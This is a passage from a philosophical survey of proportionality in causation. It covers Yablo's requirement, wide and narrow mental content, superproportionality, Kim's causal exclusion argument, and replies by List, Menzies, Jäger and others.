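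However, this seems to give the realizer all the powers it needs to cause the effect alone. Sven Walter (2007) argues that the more specific property always screens off the more general one, because it is guaranteed to contribute all the powers that the effect requires. Schroer replies that a property can have the power to cause an effect without actually causing it on a given occasion. Shoemaker can say that the cause must also be proportional to the effect, which rules out a property with many irrelevant powers. But Schroer says that Shoemaker offers surprisingly little in defense of this condition. It might express only a preference about explanations, as Brian McLaughlin thinks.

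Schroer suggests that progress depends on what causation is, and uses Ned Hall's distinction between two kinds. In one, the effect *depends* on its cause and would not have happened without it. In the other, the cause *produces* the effect. The wince seems to depend on the pain more than on B, since it would still have happened if the pain had been realized differently. If causation is production, though, there is already Jackson and Pettit's argument that the efficacious properties lie at a lower level. So the case for proportionality as a condition on causes is strongest if causation is dependence.

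### Whether the preference is only conversational

Bontly holds that mentioning the shade is misleading but not false, and that the right amount of detail varies with the occasion. A coroner, for example, might properly name the species of hemlock, *Conium maculatum* rather than *Cicuta douglasii*, though either would have killed Socrates.

A standard test of this view relies on the fact that a speaker can withdraw something she has merely implied without contradicting herself, as in "Some of the guests left, and in fact they all did." Now consider "The load's weighing 1,600 kilograms caused the collapse, though any load over 1,000 would have done the same." The second half sounds like it adds to the first rather than contradicting it. But if a cause had to be proportional, the second half would show that the first was false. Touborg could reply that we keep the more general event out of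 the domain, but the speaker has just mentioned it.

The test favors Bontly over the strict requirement, but it doesn't show that proportionality is *only* a matter of conversation. Sophie would have pecked at any red patch and at no green one, whatever anyone says about her. A claim can leave out such a fact and still be true. Woodward grants this in *Proportionality* when he accepts an example from Shapiro and Sober (2012), in which a quantity Y is 6 whenever X is either 3 or 22, and X's being 3 can still cause Y to be 6.

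### What people prefer

Both Kim and his critics have appealed to ordinary intuitions about causes. Blanchard, Murray and Lombrozo (2022), in *Experiments on Causal Exclusion*, tested some of these intuitions. They avoided examples about the mind, because many people may not think minds are physical, and instead used an invented plant and an invented kind of rock from a fictional planet.

In one version of the first experiment, participants read that lizards get a harmless condition, arteritis, when they eat plants called yorgis. Some participants read that all yorgis consist of heavy "alpha-molecules", which bump against the lizards' arteries and crack the linings. Others read that some yorgis consist instead of pointy "beta-molecules", which tear the linings. Everyone then read about a lizard that ate a yorgi made of alpha-molecules and got arteritis. They had to choose whether the plant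 caused arteritis because it was a yorgi or because it was made of alpha-molecules.

The researchers analyzed responses from 68 people after excluding 12 who failed comprehension checks. The main result concerned the 52 who agreed that a yorgi is nothing more than its molecules. When all yorgis had the same makeup, these participants strongly preferred the molecular explanation (p < .001). When yorgis came in two kinds, they showed no significant preference (p = .361). The difference between the conditions was significant (χ² = 12.08, p = .001) and remained significant when all 68 were included.

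Kim's view suggests that the higher-level explanation should look worse when the property has several realizers. Participants found it better, as defenders of proportionality would expect. But those who deny that overly specific properties are causes would expect most people to reject the molecular explanation in that condition, and they didn't. From three experiments, Blanchard and colleagues conclude that people are willing to count both a property and its realizers as causes, and don't mind that the effect then has more than one cause. A forced choice between two "because" statements cannot by itself show whether people think the rejected one is false.

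Two simpler hypotheses also fail to explain why the number of realizers made a difference. Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor (2016) found that non-experts prefer reductive explanations of scientific findings, which would favor the molecules in both conditions. Johnson and Keil (2014) found that people tend to match the level of a cause to the level of its effect, which would favor the yorgi in both conditions.

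Other work suggests that people sometimes prefer causes that are *more* general than proportionality recommends. In *Going Against the Grain of Proportionality*, Kinney and Lombrozo imagine that one brand of cigarettes is slightly more likely than others to cause lung cancer. A variable that includes the brand gives more information about what cancer depends on, but someone who only wants to avoid cancer needs to know not to smoke, and can ignore the brand. At the time, they knew of no study that had directly tested whether people discard information in this way when they make general causal claims. Their later paper, *Building compressed causal models of the world*, develops a formal theory on which people trade off the information in a causal model against its simplicity.

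The level of detail may also reveal what the speaker cares about. Kinney and Lombrozo (2024), in *Tell me your (cognitive) budget, and I'll tell you what you value*, compare the claim that living in a neighborhood with many families with children increases bicycle purchases with the claim that living in an *affluent* neighborhood of that kind does. The second claim can suggest that affluence is prominent in how the speaker thinks about society. This fits Touborg's idea that our purposes help determine which causes we cite, though she discusses single events rather than general claims.

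### The readings that survive

The strict requirement, on which every more general event competes and only a proportional event is a cause, fails in the cases of hemlock and Suzy's throw. Touborg's version avoids this problem if we accept that causation is relative to a domain. Yablo's own version, on which we normally prefer the more proportional of two candidates, also avoids it if we can count pain as natural or cohesive without relying on physics. The claim that proportional causes *explain* better is the least vulnerable, since it allows that hemlock killed Socrates. Even this claim needs some restriction like McDonald's, because "a red target or food or a tickle" is a poor explanation as well as a strange cause.

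The choice among them affects what we can say about neural state B. Only the strict requirement implies without qualification that B did not cause the wince, though Touborg can say so relative to a domain that includes the pain.

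## Proportionality applied to wide content

Yablo's argument for preferring pain to neural state B seems to count against Oscar's desire for water as the cause of his reaching. Pain screens off B from the wince, and the Twin Earth case suggests that Oscar's internal state likewise screens off his desire from the reaching.

Yablo raises this problem for his own view. Anyone who defends the causal relevance of pain on the ground that causes shouldn't include unneeded detail seems to have given up the causal relevance of wide content. Yablo answered the objection in "Wide Causation" (1997) and, more briefly, in *The Seven Habits of Highly Effective Thinkers* (2000) and *Superproportionality and Mind-Body Relations* (2001).

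### Thick and thin desires

The objection overlooks a restriction in the requirement. A candidate cause fails the requirement if one of its own *parts* screens it off, or if it doesn't screen off the states that it is part of. Being screened off by something else doesn't disqualify it.

Here, a weaker state is part of a stronger one that includes it, as pain is part of B. So if someone could be in one state without being in another, the second isn't part of the first.

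Whether Oscar's narrow state is part of his desire depends on which state we call his desire. Suppose the narrow state is wanting the clear, drinkable liquid from around here. We might use "Oscar's desire" for the state of wanting water *and thinking of it as the clear, drinkable liquid from around here*. Yablo calls a state like this thick, because a narrow state would remain if we ignored its connection with water. We might also use the phrase for the thin state of wanting water, however one thinks of it. The woman who grew up with brown water wants water too, but she isn't in Oscar's narrow state, so the narrow state isn't part of the thin desire.

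The thin desire isn't part of the narrow state either, since Twin Oscar is in the narrow state and doesn't want water. Someone who is in both has the thick desire. Here is how the three fare as candidate causes of Oscar's reaching:

| Candidate cause | Does one of its parts screen it off? | Does it screen off the thick desire that includes it? |
|---|---|---|
| Thin desire: wanting water, however one thinks of it | No. The narrow state screens it off, but the narrow state isn't one of its parts. | Yes, provided that Oscar would still have reached if he had wanted water but thought of it in some other way. |
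| Narrow state: wanting the clear, drinkable liquid from around here | No, provided that nothing weaker, such as wanting any drink at all, would have had the same effect. | Yes. If Oscar had been in the narrow state without wanting water, as his twin is, he would still have reached. |
| Thick desire: wanting water and thinking of it as the clear, drinkable liquid from around here | Yes. The narrow state is one of its parts and screens it off. | Not applicable. |

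Proportionality rules out the thick desire but not the thin desire or the narrow state, and it doesn't rank those two because neither is part of the other. Yablo concludes that proportionality may be a problem for thick beliefs and desires but not for thin ones. This should be welcome to anyone defending everyday explanations, because everyday reports of what people want are usually thin. "She wants some water" can be true of both a chemist and a child, and we can't tell from it how either of them thinks of water.

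### Superproportionality

To rule out the thin desire, a critic needs a stronger principle, which Yablo calls *superproportionality*. On this principle, c causes e only if no other candidate cause screens off c, and c screens off every other candidate. This principle drops the restriction to parts, so the narrow state can disqualify the thin desire.

The principle would also disqualify many ordinary causes. In the row of three dominoes, the last domino would still have fallen if someone had flicked the middle one while the first stood still, so the middle domino's fall screens off the first's. If the first domino had fallen but someone had caught the middle one, the last would have stayed up, so the first domino's fall doesn't screen off the middle one's. Superproportionality therefore implies that the first domino's fall did not cause the last one's, though it plainly did.

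Yablo finds the same reasoning in Bertrand Russell's "On the Notion of Cause". A cause that comes before its effect has to work through an intermediary. The cause isn't enough, because the effect would not have followed without the intermediary, and it isn't required, because once the intermediary is there it makes no difference whether the cause occurred. On this reasoning, causes can only be simultaneous with their effects. Russell meant this to discredit the notion of cause altogether, but Yablo thinks it discredits the demand that a cause screen off everything else.

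The nerve signals that follow a desire screen it off, but nobody worries that the desire therefore causes nothing. Yablo asks why it should be any worse if a simultaneous internal state screens it off. Russell's argument would require a cause to occur at the same time as its effect. Similarly, if the twin argument relied on superproportionality, it would come close to requiring a cause to occur in all the same possible situations as its effect, because whenever the cause or the effect could occur without the other, some other candidate may be able to eliminate the cause.

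Yablo estimates how often the principle would leave an effect with no cause at all. Suppose that n candidates compete to be the cause of e. For any two of them, a and b, we can ask whether e would have occurred if a had occurred without b, and whether e would have occurred if b had occurred without a. Yablo treats each answer as equally likely to be yes or no. For a to survive the comparison, e must occur with a alone and not with b alone, which has a probability of 1/4. To survive altogether, a has to come through all n − 1 comparisons, which has a probability of (1/4)<sup>n−1</sup>. So a given candidate is out with probability 1 − (1/4)<sup>n−1</sup>, and Yablo multiplies these probabilities to get the chance that every candidate is out:

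(1 − (1/4)<sup>n−1</sup>)<sup>n</sup>

For two candidates this is (3/4)², or about 56%.

Multiplying is strictly correct only if the candidates' fates are independent, and they aren't, because a candidate can survive only by eliminating its rivals. With two candidates there are four equally likely pairs of answers. If e would have occurred with a alone but not with b alone, a survives. If e would have occurred with b alone but not with a alone, b survives. If e would have occurred with either alone, each screens off the other and both are out. If e would have occurred with neither alone, neither is enough and both are out again. So the chance that both are out is exactly 50%. More generally, at most one candidate can survive, so we can add up the candidates' chances of surviving, and the chance that none does is:

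1 − n/4<sup>n−1</sup>

| Number of candidates | Yablo's formula | Exact figure |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 56% | 50% |
| 3 | 82% | 81% |
| 4 | 94% | 94% |
| 5 | 98% | 98% |
| 6 | 99% | 99% |

Yablo says in a note that his independence assumption isn't strictly true but that the formula is close enough. He is right, and his conclusion stands that if superproportionality were correct, most effects with several candidate causes would have no cause.

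Ordinary proportionality eliminates far fewer candidates than superproportionality. Suppose a is part of b. Then b can't occur without a, so we only have to ask whether e would have occurred if a had occurred without b. If so, a eliminates b, and if not, b eliminates a, so exactly one of them is left. Yablo notes that if only parts and wholes can eliminate one another, it takes at least four candidates for all of them to be eliminated, and that this will be rare even then. He says that ordinary proportionality keeps a candidate "alive until something better comes along", whereas superproportionality lets inferior candidates eliminate it.

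The calculation is less persuasive against a critic who has a particular rival in mind. Yablo says that any estimate other than even odds would only increase the chance that every candidate fails. That is true if the odds are the same for every question, because p(1 − p) is never more than 1/4, but not if some candidates are systematically better than others. The critic thinks that internal states are better candidates than wide ones, because the surroundings can move the arm only through what is inside. So he might propose a more modest principle, that a wide state doesn't cause a movement if a simultaneous internal state of the thinker screens it off. This principle doesn't count against dominoes, and it doesn't leave movements without causes, since it never eliminates an internal state. It also gives the right result for Dretske's vending machine, because the coin's makeup screens off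 its being a quarter.

But this principle comes close to assuming what the critic wants to prove. It subjects wide states to a test that other states don't have to pass, and the only reason for doing so is that causation is local. Burge and others accept that causation is local but deny that this makes content idle. Lalor (1997), in *It Is What You Think*, goes further and denies that the causal powers of states with content must depend only on local microstructure. He also denies that we should worry about content merely because a state could have lacked its content and had the same effects. So Yablo has shown that the twin case and proportionality don't together refute wide causes. The critic needs another argument, though perhaps a fairly simple one would do.

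### Unity, matching and tracking

Even if wide states aren't out of proportion to what they seem to cause, we might wonder what they offer that narrow states don't. Yablo describes three ways in which a wide state might be better proportioned to an effect than competing narrow states.

He calls one of them the *unity* model. It starts from W. V. Quine's example of a cat that jumps onto a roof because it wants to get onto that roof. Many physiological states would count as wanting to get onto the roof, and Quine thought that no manageable anatomical description could cover them all, even if we knew everything about cats. Their common feature is their relation to the roof.

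Yablo's own example is that he gets anxious whenever he believes he is in Paris. Someone looking for a narrow cause might suggest the belief that he is in a place with wine, baguettes and unfiltered cigarettes. But he would still have been anxious if he had come to believe he was in Paris without thinking of baguettes, for example because of a street sign, an announcement on a train or something a friend told him. According to Yablo, the ways he might think of himself as being in Paris are so varied and open-ended that no natural description in narrow terms would include them all.

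This is convincing if nothing inside him connects the different routes to his anxiety. But perhaps they all lead him to the thought he would express by saying "I'm in Paris", and that thought makes him anxious. Then a simple internal state accounts for the anxiety whichever route he takes. A duplicate of him in a Twin Earth city also called "Paris" would be in the same state and just as anxious. So the unity model works best for creatures without a single mental label for the thing they're thinking about, which may include Quine's cat, and for comparisons between thinkers who label it differently.

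In the *matching* model, the effect depends on whether the thinker's internal state fits the environment, and much less on the details of either. Yablo imagines winning a prize on a game show because his beliefs about snack food are mostly correct. An explanation that listed his particular true beliefs, such as that salty snacks make people thirsty and that most people prefer regular soda to diet, would be too specific. He would still have won if the hosts had asked other questions about snacks. He would even have won if salty snacks had not made people thirsty, provided that his beliefs had been different too.

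The model shows that we sometimes need to mention the relation between what is in someone's head and what is outside it, but not that the content of his beliefs is wide. Even a belief with narrow content can be true in one environment and false in another, so someone who thinks all content is narrow can agree that the contestant won because his beliefs were correct.

Yablo's *tracking* model concerns effects that depend on the thinker's keeping track of the environment as it changes. Suppose a fielder sees a ball and catches it a moment later. We could try to explain the catch by her having an experience as of a ball at a certain place, together with the ball's being there. Yablo prefers to explain it by her seeing the ball, for two reasons. First, the ball's particular location matters less than her representing that location accurately, wherever it was. Second, someone who sees a ball is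 well placed to keep representing it accurately as it moves.

Suppose the fielder is wearing a headset that plays a recording of another game, and by coincidence the recorded ball is for one instant exactly where the real ball is. She then has the right experience, and the ball is in the right place, but she will almost certainly miss. If she had instead seen the ball in a slightly different place, she would probably have caught it. So seeing the ball screens off her experience and the ball's position, but they don't screen off seeing it. We could improve the rival explanation by adding that there is light between her and the ball, that her eyes are open and that her experience will change as the ball moves. But it would then be more or less a description of seeing, and no longer an explanation in terms of her internal state.

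Yablo borrows another example from Williamson, in which a man keeps digging because he knows that a mine contains gold. If he had only inferred this from a false report that the gold was in one particular spot, his belief would still have been true, but he would probably have stopped believing it when he found nothing there.

The cases differ in how much they help with Yablo's original problem. He wanted to show that wide states can cause behavior that the twins *share*, and they need not share winning a prize or catching a ball. Whether someone wins or catches something depends on what is around him, so it is not very surprising that internal states explain it badly. The fielder's case also concerns a particular ball, and as with the man reaching for his coffee, the kind of thing she sees hardly matters. Yablo's anxiety in Paris is closer to the twins' reaching, because his internal duplicate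 would be anxious too.

### Whether thin states are enough

The thin desire passes the tests in the table only if Oscar would still have reached had he thought of water in some other way, and it isn't obvious that he would have. Suppose the woman from the planet with brown water has just arrived on Earth and sees a glass of water. She wants water, but she doesn't reach for the glass because she doesn't recognize the clear liquid in it as water. If Oscar had wanted water in the way she does, he wouldn't have reached either.

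Similar cases are common in discussions of how people can think about one thing in several ways. David Chalmers's *The Components of Content* uses the example of Lois, who believes that Superman can fly but not that Clark Kent can, although Superman is Clark Kent. If Lois wants to interview Superman, then in the thin sense she wants to interview the man at the next desk, but she doesn't turn around and question him. Chalmers also points out that when I believe I am in danger, I take evasive action, but if I believe that someone is in danger without realizing it is me, I might do something quite different. For example, a man who sees in a mirror that a shelf is about to fall on someone, and doesn't recognize himself, may shout a warning instead of jumping out of the way.

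Appealing to thin states leads to a dilemma. If we leave out how Oscar thinks of water, wanting water may not be enough to make him reach, since he could want it in ways that would not have moved his arm. If we include how he thinks of water, the desire becomes thick, and the narrow state that is part of it screens it off.

One reply is that the test concerns only situations much like the actual one. If Oscar had not thought of water in exactly the way he does, he would probably have thought of it in a slightly different way, perhaps as the stuff that comes out of the tap, and he would still have reached. The woman from the other planet is too remote a possibility to count. This reply is fair if the narrow state is a very specific way of thinking. But the critic can choose a more general one, such as wanting a liquid that one thinks of as looking like *that*, said while looking at the glass.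 Without this state, even in the most similar situations, Oscar would no longer think that the glass contains what he wants, so wanting water would not be enough to make him reach.

Another reply is that Oscar's desire never moves him by itself. He reaches because he wants water *and believes that the glass contains water*, and perhaps the two thin states together are enough. The woman from the planet with brown water is then no longer a counterexample, because she doesn't believe that the glass contains water. But some people have both states and fail to put them together. A chemistry student who hasn't learned that water is H2O might want some H2O for an experiment, believe that the glass on his desk contains water, and go to look for H2O in the storeroom. In the thin sense he wants water and believes that the glass contains it, but he doesn't reach for the glass.

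We could exclude the student by requiring that the thinker think of water in the *same* way in the belief and in the desire, without specifying that way. This covers the chemist, the child and Oscar, along with the woman once she learns what the clear liquid is. But it brings back an internal surrogate. Anyone who meets the requirement also meets a weaker one: there is something that he wants and believes the glass contains, and he thinks of it in the same way both times. Twin Oscar meets this weaker requirement with respect to twater, and that is enough to make him reach. So the state described by the original requirement has a part, shared by the twins, that screens it off. That state is thick in every way that matters here, although it leaves open how the thinker thinks of water.

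Michael Devitt's work suggests another way out. In *A Priori Convictions about Psychology*, a reply to critics of his book *Coming to Our Senses* (1996), he assumes for the sake of argument that we think in mental sentences, and asks which property of a mental word explains its role in producing intentional behavior. His answer is the property of purporting to refer to something in a certain way. If the "certain way" could consist partly in a causal chain from the thing to the thinker, then adding a way of thinking to the desire for water would not just add an internal state. But this helps only up to a point, because the brown-water case shows that whatever we add must determine whether Oscar recognizes what is in the glass, and it is hard to see how a causal chain could do that except through its effects inside him.

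Dretske's vending machine suggests that Yablo can't drop the requirement that a cause be enough for its effect. Being a quarter is a thin property in the relevant sense, because the mint could make quarters out of something else. No particular makeup is part of being a quarter, so the property contains no makeup that could screen it off. If that were all that mattered, we could say that the machine responds to coins because they are quarters as justifiably as we say that Oscar reaches because he wants water. The requirement blocks this result, since being a quarter isn't enough to make the machine respond, and a quarter of a different weight would have dropped straight through.

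Still, Oscar can learn, unlike the machine. If he moved to a place where water was brown, he would soon learn to recognize it and would reach for brown liquids when he wanted water. The machine would need someone to adjust it, as British vending machines did when the Royal Mint began making five- and ten-pence coins from plated steel. Over a period of years, then, being a quarter does explain which coins machines accept, because people keep adjusting the machines to accept quarters. Likewise, wanting water explains what Oscar drinks over a lifetime better than it explains why his arm moved on one occasion.

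Yablo's later work may give him another reply. In *Relevance without Minimality*, he warns against relying too much on what would have happened otherwise, because Z can contribute causally to Y even if Y would still have obtained, on some other basis, without Z. A common explanation, he says, is that Z belongs to a larger condition X that is sufficient for Y, and the rest of X isn't sufficient without Z, but a backup condition would have brought Y about anyway. Perhaps Twin Oscar's desire for twater is like a backup, in which case the fact that Oscar would also have reached if he had wanted twater doesn't show that his desire for water contributed nothing.

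But this standard gives different results for thick and thin desires. If we take the connection with water away from the thick desire, the narrow state remains and is sufficient by itself, so the connection contributes nothing. If we take it away from the thin desire, we are left with little more than wanting something or other, which isn't sufficient. So the connection with water would count as contributing if the thin desire and the rest of Oscar's circumstances were sufficient to begin with, and the dilemma depends on whether they were.

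### Two local optima

Yablo has another answer, which doesn't require thin states to be perfectly proportional. According to *Proportionality in Causation, Part II*, his papers of 1997 and 2003 suggest that a wide state and an internal state may each be a *local* optimum in the trade-off between proportionality and naturalness. A state is a local optimum if it strikes a better balance than any state only slightly different from it, even if a very different state does better still.

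Oscar's desire for water includes a detail that makes no difference to his reaching, namely that he wants H2O and not XYZ. If we remove it, we get the state of wanting water or twater, which is more proportional but less natural. His narrow state also includes unneeded detail, because he would have reached even if he had thought of the liquid as slightly cloudy. If we keep removing such details, we end up with an untidy range of ways of thinking of the liquid. So neither state can be made more proportional without becoming less natural.

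This answer has the advantage of explaining why we might cite the wide desire without implying that the movement requires the desire's environmental part. However, instead of replacing water with "water or twater", we could take a different small step, to the state of wanting something that one believes the glass contains, where one thinks of it in the same way in the desire and the belief. This state seems more proportional than the desire for water and, at least by a psychologist's standards, no less natural. The most familiar generalizations in psychology are about people who want something and believe that they can get it by acting in a certain way. If this step is an improvement, the desire for water isn't a local optimum with respect to this movement.

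Yablo's 2003 definition of causal relevance also lets thin states qualify a little too easily. In the survey's example, a bridge fell because a bolt snapped suddenly, and would have stood if the bolt had snapped slowly. The bolt's snapping therefore isn't enough for the collapse, but it counts as proportional on the 2003 definition, presumably because snapping suddenly is no more natural than snapping. The thin desire would qualify for the same reason. It might not be enough for Oscar's reaching without a particular way of thinking of water, but wanting water in that way is no more natural than wanting water.

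Yablo's definition was about which *properties* are relevant to an effect, but the survey criticizes it as an account of proportionality for events. As an account of relevance, it gives a reasonable result for the bolt, since the snapping surely had something to do with the collapse even if its suddenness was also needed. In the same way, wanting water may have something to do with Oscar's reaching even if it had to be combined with a suitable way of thinking of water. But this makes the wide desire relevant without showing that it is more proportional to the movement than the narrow state.

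If both states are optimal in this sense, both may cause the same movement, which raises a difficulty that didn't arise for pain. Yablo could say that pain doesn't compete with neural state B because pain is part of B, and a part doesn't compete with its whole. But the thin desire for water isn't part of Oscar's neural state N, since Twin Oscar is in N without wanting water. At most, the desire is part of a larger state that includes N along with Oscar's history and surroundings, and it is far from clear that this larger state moves his arm.

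## The causal exclusion argument and the replies to it

Jaegwon Kim's causal exclusion argument is the most developed version of the worry that lower-level physical causes leave mental properties with no causal role. Yablo replies that a part doesn't compete with its whole, and program explanation is another reply. Both work better for pain than for Oscar's desire for water.

### Kim's premises

Kim's target is *nonreductive physicalism*, the view that mental properties depend on physical properties without being identical to them, and that they cause things. His argument has four premises:

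1. *Closure*: every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause.
2. *Distinctness*: mental properties are not physical properties.
3. *No systematic overdetermination*: mental and physical causes don't regularly bring about the same effect twice over, like two snipers whose bullets reach the victim together.
4. *Exclusion*: in the wording of *Type Physicalism and Causal Exclusion*, no event has more than one sufficient cause at a given time, unless it is a genuine case of overdetermination.

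Suppose again that a woman in pain winces. By closure, some physical event, presumably neural state B, is sufficient for the wince. By distinctness, her pain isn't B. If her pain were also sufficient, the wince would be overdetermined, and so would every other wince, which the third premise rules out. So her pain didn't cause the wince, and the same reasoning applies to any supposed mental cause of a physical event.

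Gibbons (2006), in *Mental Causation without Downward Causation*, explains why it is hard for mental events to cause even other mental events without also causing physical ones. Suppose a pain causes fear. The fear depends on some neural state, and the pain cannot produce the fear without producing that state. If the pain has to cause the neural state first, then a mental event still has a physical effect.

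Each premise has some support. In support of closure, the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and the Causal Exclusion Problem* traces behavior back to the neurotransmitters that motor neurons release, and on to earlier physical causes. Some philosophers doubt closure, and Harbecke mentions an argument that the fundamental laws of physics have no direction of time and so contain no causes and effects. Multiple realizability supports distinctness. Against overdetermination, it seems extravagant to believe in causes that are always redundant. Jäger reports that Kim considered the exclusion principle "virtually an analytic truth".

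Gibbons distinguishes two closure principles. The weaker one, Premise 1, would be true even if angels helped to cause every physical event, as long as each event also had a sufficient physical cause. This is why Kim needs the last two premises. Gibbons prefers the stronger principle that *only* physical kinds are causally relevant to the physical properties of physical effects. Distinctness then entails that mental kinds aren't relevant to those properties, so the argument doesn't need exclusion. His evidence is that brain scanners work as expected, though engineers designed them using the physics that holds outside brains. This is good evidence that minds don't add new forces, but much weaker evidence against pains that act through the ordinary forces, the only kind nonreductive physicalists believe in. Gibbons treats this merely redundant kind of mental causation as a last resort.

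### What each reply gives up

Some philosophers reject distinctness and say that each mental event is a physical event. Gibbons thinks this solves the problem for events, but the problem returns when we ask which of an event's properties were relevant to its effect.

Jackson and Pettit concede that content isn't efficacious, so they agree with Kim's conclusion if by "cause" he means a property that produces the effect. They reject the exclusion principle only for causal relevance, since the boiling of the water and the motion of particular molecules can both be causally relevant to the same effect. Their reply requires no special theory of how pain is related to the brain, which is an advantage, but anyone who thinks causes must produce their effects will see it as conceding the argument to Kim.

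Yablo rejects the exclusion principle for cases where one candidate cause is part of the other. B and the pain aren't identical, but they aren't separate causes like the snipers either. Harbecke calls theories of this kind "the new compatibilism" and argues that they face a trilemma. For Yablo, the essence of B includes the essence of the pain. His theory seems to collapse into an identity theory if the mental properties that make up these essences are physical, and into dualism if they aren't. Leaving the question open isn't satisfactory either.

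Commentators disagree about whether Yablo thinks pain and B compete. Gibbons classifies his view as noncompetitive, while Tiehen's *Disproportional mental causation* (2011) criticizes it for making mental states and their realizers compete. Both readings have some basis, since Yablo denies that the pain is irrelevant to the wince just because B is sufficient for it, but also thinks that the more proportional of the two normally counts as *the cause*.

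Tiehen objects to this second claim, arguing that a mental state can cause an effect to which it isn't proportional. Suppose a woman's toothache makes her squeeze the arm of the dentist's chair with a force of exactly 212 newtons. If other neurons had realized the pain, she would have squeezed slightly harder or more gently. B is more proportional to that exact force than the pain is, but it would be odd to deny that the toothache made her squeeze that hard. Tiehen argues that noncompetitive theories handle such cases better because they can count both the pain and B as causes.

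Eberhardt, Fang and Zhang (2024) reach a similar conclusion in *Proportionality and the Effect-of-Cause Question* by starting from the cause and asking about its effects. Suppose a pigeon pecks at all red food, and we want to know what effect scarlet food has. If only proportional causes have effects, the answer is "none", which doesn't help a keeper who has only scarlet food and wants the pigeon to peck. They conclude that scarlet food does cause pecking, although redness is the better answer when we ask what caused the pecking. Both objections count against the strict requirement, but not against Yablo's more cautious claim that we normally prefer the more proportional candidate.

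In his own reply, Gibbons takes competition further than Yablo does. He thinks that mental and physical properties compete, and that mental properties are the relevant ones for mental effects and physical properties for physical effects. A pain's being a pain is relevant to the fear it causes, and the neural properties are relevant to the physical properties of the fear's realizer. This keeps the strong form of closure and avoids epiphenomenalism. But it means that wanting water explains Oscar's *trying to get water* and not the movement of his arm, which Yablo wanted to explain.

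### When exclusion holds for difference-makers

In *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle*, List and Menzies examine whether the exclusion principle holds if causes are difference-makers, meaning that across relevantly similar situations an effect must be present when its cause is present and absent when its cause is absent.

Their main example, taken from Woodward, is an experiment by the neuroscientist Richard Andersen and his colleagues at Caltech. They recorded individual neurons in an area of monkeys' brains that encodes plans to reach for things, and wrote a program to predict from the recordings which of eight targets a monkey would reach for. The program was right 67.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. It used average firing rates, and many different sequences of firing by individual neurons give the same average, so a monkey can have the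 same intention with many different firing patterns.

Suppose a monkey's intention to reach for some fruit makes a difference to its reaching, and a particular firing pattern realizes the intention. The pattern also makes a difference if the monkey reaches in the most similar situations with the pattern and doesn't reach in the most similar situations without it. The first condition is met because the pattern actually occurred, so the most similar situations with it are among the most similar ones with the intention, and the monkey reaches in all of those. In some of the most similar situations without the pattern, the monkey may not have the intention, and then it doesn't reach. In the others, a different pattern realizes the intention, so the second condition is met only if the monkey doesn't reach in those.

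List and Menzies consider a monkey whose intention to reach for a target is realized by a particular neural pattern, and they look at the closest possible worlds in which that pattern is absent. If the monkey still reaches in at least some of those worlds, the causal relation is *realization-insensitive*. The intention then makes a difference to the reaching and the pattern doesn't, so the higher-level cause excludes the lower-level one, which List and Menzies call *downwards exclusion*. If the monkey reaches in none of those worlds, the relation is *realization-sensitive*, both the intention and the pattern are difference-makers, and exclusion fails.

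The pigeon can illustrate the other possibilities. Suppose someone has trained her to peck only at crimson, and she pecks at a crimson patch. If the patch could easily have been scarlet, its being red doesn't make a difference to her pecking, because she might have seen a red patch and not pecked. The shade then excludes the redness, which is the kind of exclusion Kim had in mind. Now suppose the laboratory buys only crimson paint, so that a patch would be scarlet only if the paint shop mixed up an order. In all the most similar situations with a red patch, the patch is crimson and she pecks.

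| | Monkey that intends to reach | Crimson-trained pigeon, other reds common | Crimson-trained pigeon, other reds rare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher-level property | Intention | Red | Red |
| Lower-level property | Exact firing pattern | Crimson | Crimson |
| Effect always occurs with the higher-level property? | Yes | No, because the patch might be scarlet | Yes |
| Effect absent without the higher-level property? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
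| Effect always occurs with the lower-level property? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Effect absent without the lower-level property? | No, because another pattern would do | Yes | Yes |
| What makes a difference? | Intention only | Crimson only | Both |

On this account, whether exclusion holds depends on the particular system, so we can't settle it just by thinking about the concept of causation. List and Menzies think most higher-level causes are like the monkey's intention, because we expect a real cause to keep having its effect when the circumstances change a little. They borrow a contrast from David Lewis. A shot at point-blank range would kill in almost any circumstances. Lewis also imagines writing a reference that gets someone a job, so that a rival candidate takes a post in another city, marries there and has descendants, all of whom eventually die. Those deaths depended on his letter, but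 we are reluctant to say the letter caused them, because so many small changes would have broken the connection.

Kim replies that he means causation as *production*, a stronger relation than one event's depending on another. List and Menzies complain that neither he nor Elizabeth Anscombe, whose account he cites, says what production is. If producing an effect meant only reliably guaranteeing it, a man's taking contraceptive pills would produce his not getting pregnant. That is a fair objection to that definition, but it doesn't show that the notion is empty. We understand quite well what the molecules did to the flask that the water's temperature didn't. Jackson and Pettit rely on the same notion when they say that content isn't efficacious.

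### Jäger's two objections

Jäger uses his example of a box with one crimson disk and one blue disk to argue that List and Menzies's account counts too many things as causes. The example also raises a problem for realization-sensitivity. If the disk hadn't been crimson, it would have been blue, so none of the most similar situations without a crimson disk has a red one. The condition for sensitivity is therefore trivially true, and the account classifies Sophie's pecking as sensitive to the shade, although she would have pecked at any shade of red.

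His other objection is that List and Menzies's results depend on how far we look for relevantly similar situations. They have to look beyond the actual one to keep their first test from being trivial. Jäger considers someone who waves for a taxi. If we include very few other situations, both her intention to wave for a taxi and the vaguer intention to wave are causes. If we include situations in which she intends to wave at a friend, only the intention to wave for a taxi is. If we also include some in which she is distracted and doesn't wave, neither is. Jäger proves that whenever two such candidates both count as causes, we can change which situations we include so that only one of them does.

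He doubts that ordinary usage can tell us where the boundary is. Suppose Anna bets Beth a dollar that if she flicks a switch, the light will come on. She flicks it, and the light comes on. Beth owes her the dollar even if the fuse was unreliable and the light could easily have stayed off. So people don't seem to understand conditionals the way List and Menzies need them to.

Jäger's replacement uses Yablo's two conditions, that a cause be enough for its effect and required for it, while ignoring artificial lists of alternatives. On this account, the exclusion principle for difference-makers is true. If the pain is a cause of the wince, it is enough for the wince, so no particular realizer is required. But a cause has to be required, so the neural state B isn't a cause. This doesn't help Kim, because the principle excludes the neural state rather than the pain. Jäger gives up the premise of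 closure, understood as the claim that every physical effect has a microphysical difference-maker.

### Sufficiency in place of causation

Kim's principle, however, was about sufficient causes, and *Proportionality in Causation, Part II* points out that showing B to be too specific to be the cause doesn't answer it, because B was still sufficient for the wince. A critic can grant that the pain is a better-proportioned candidate and still ask what it contributed causally if B was already sufficient.

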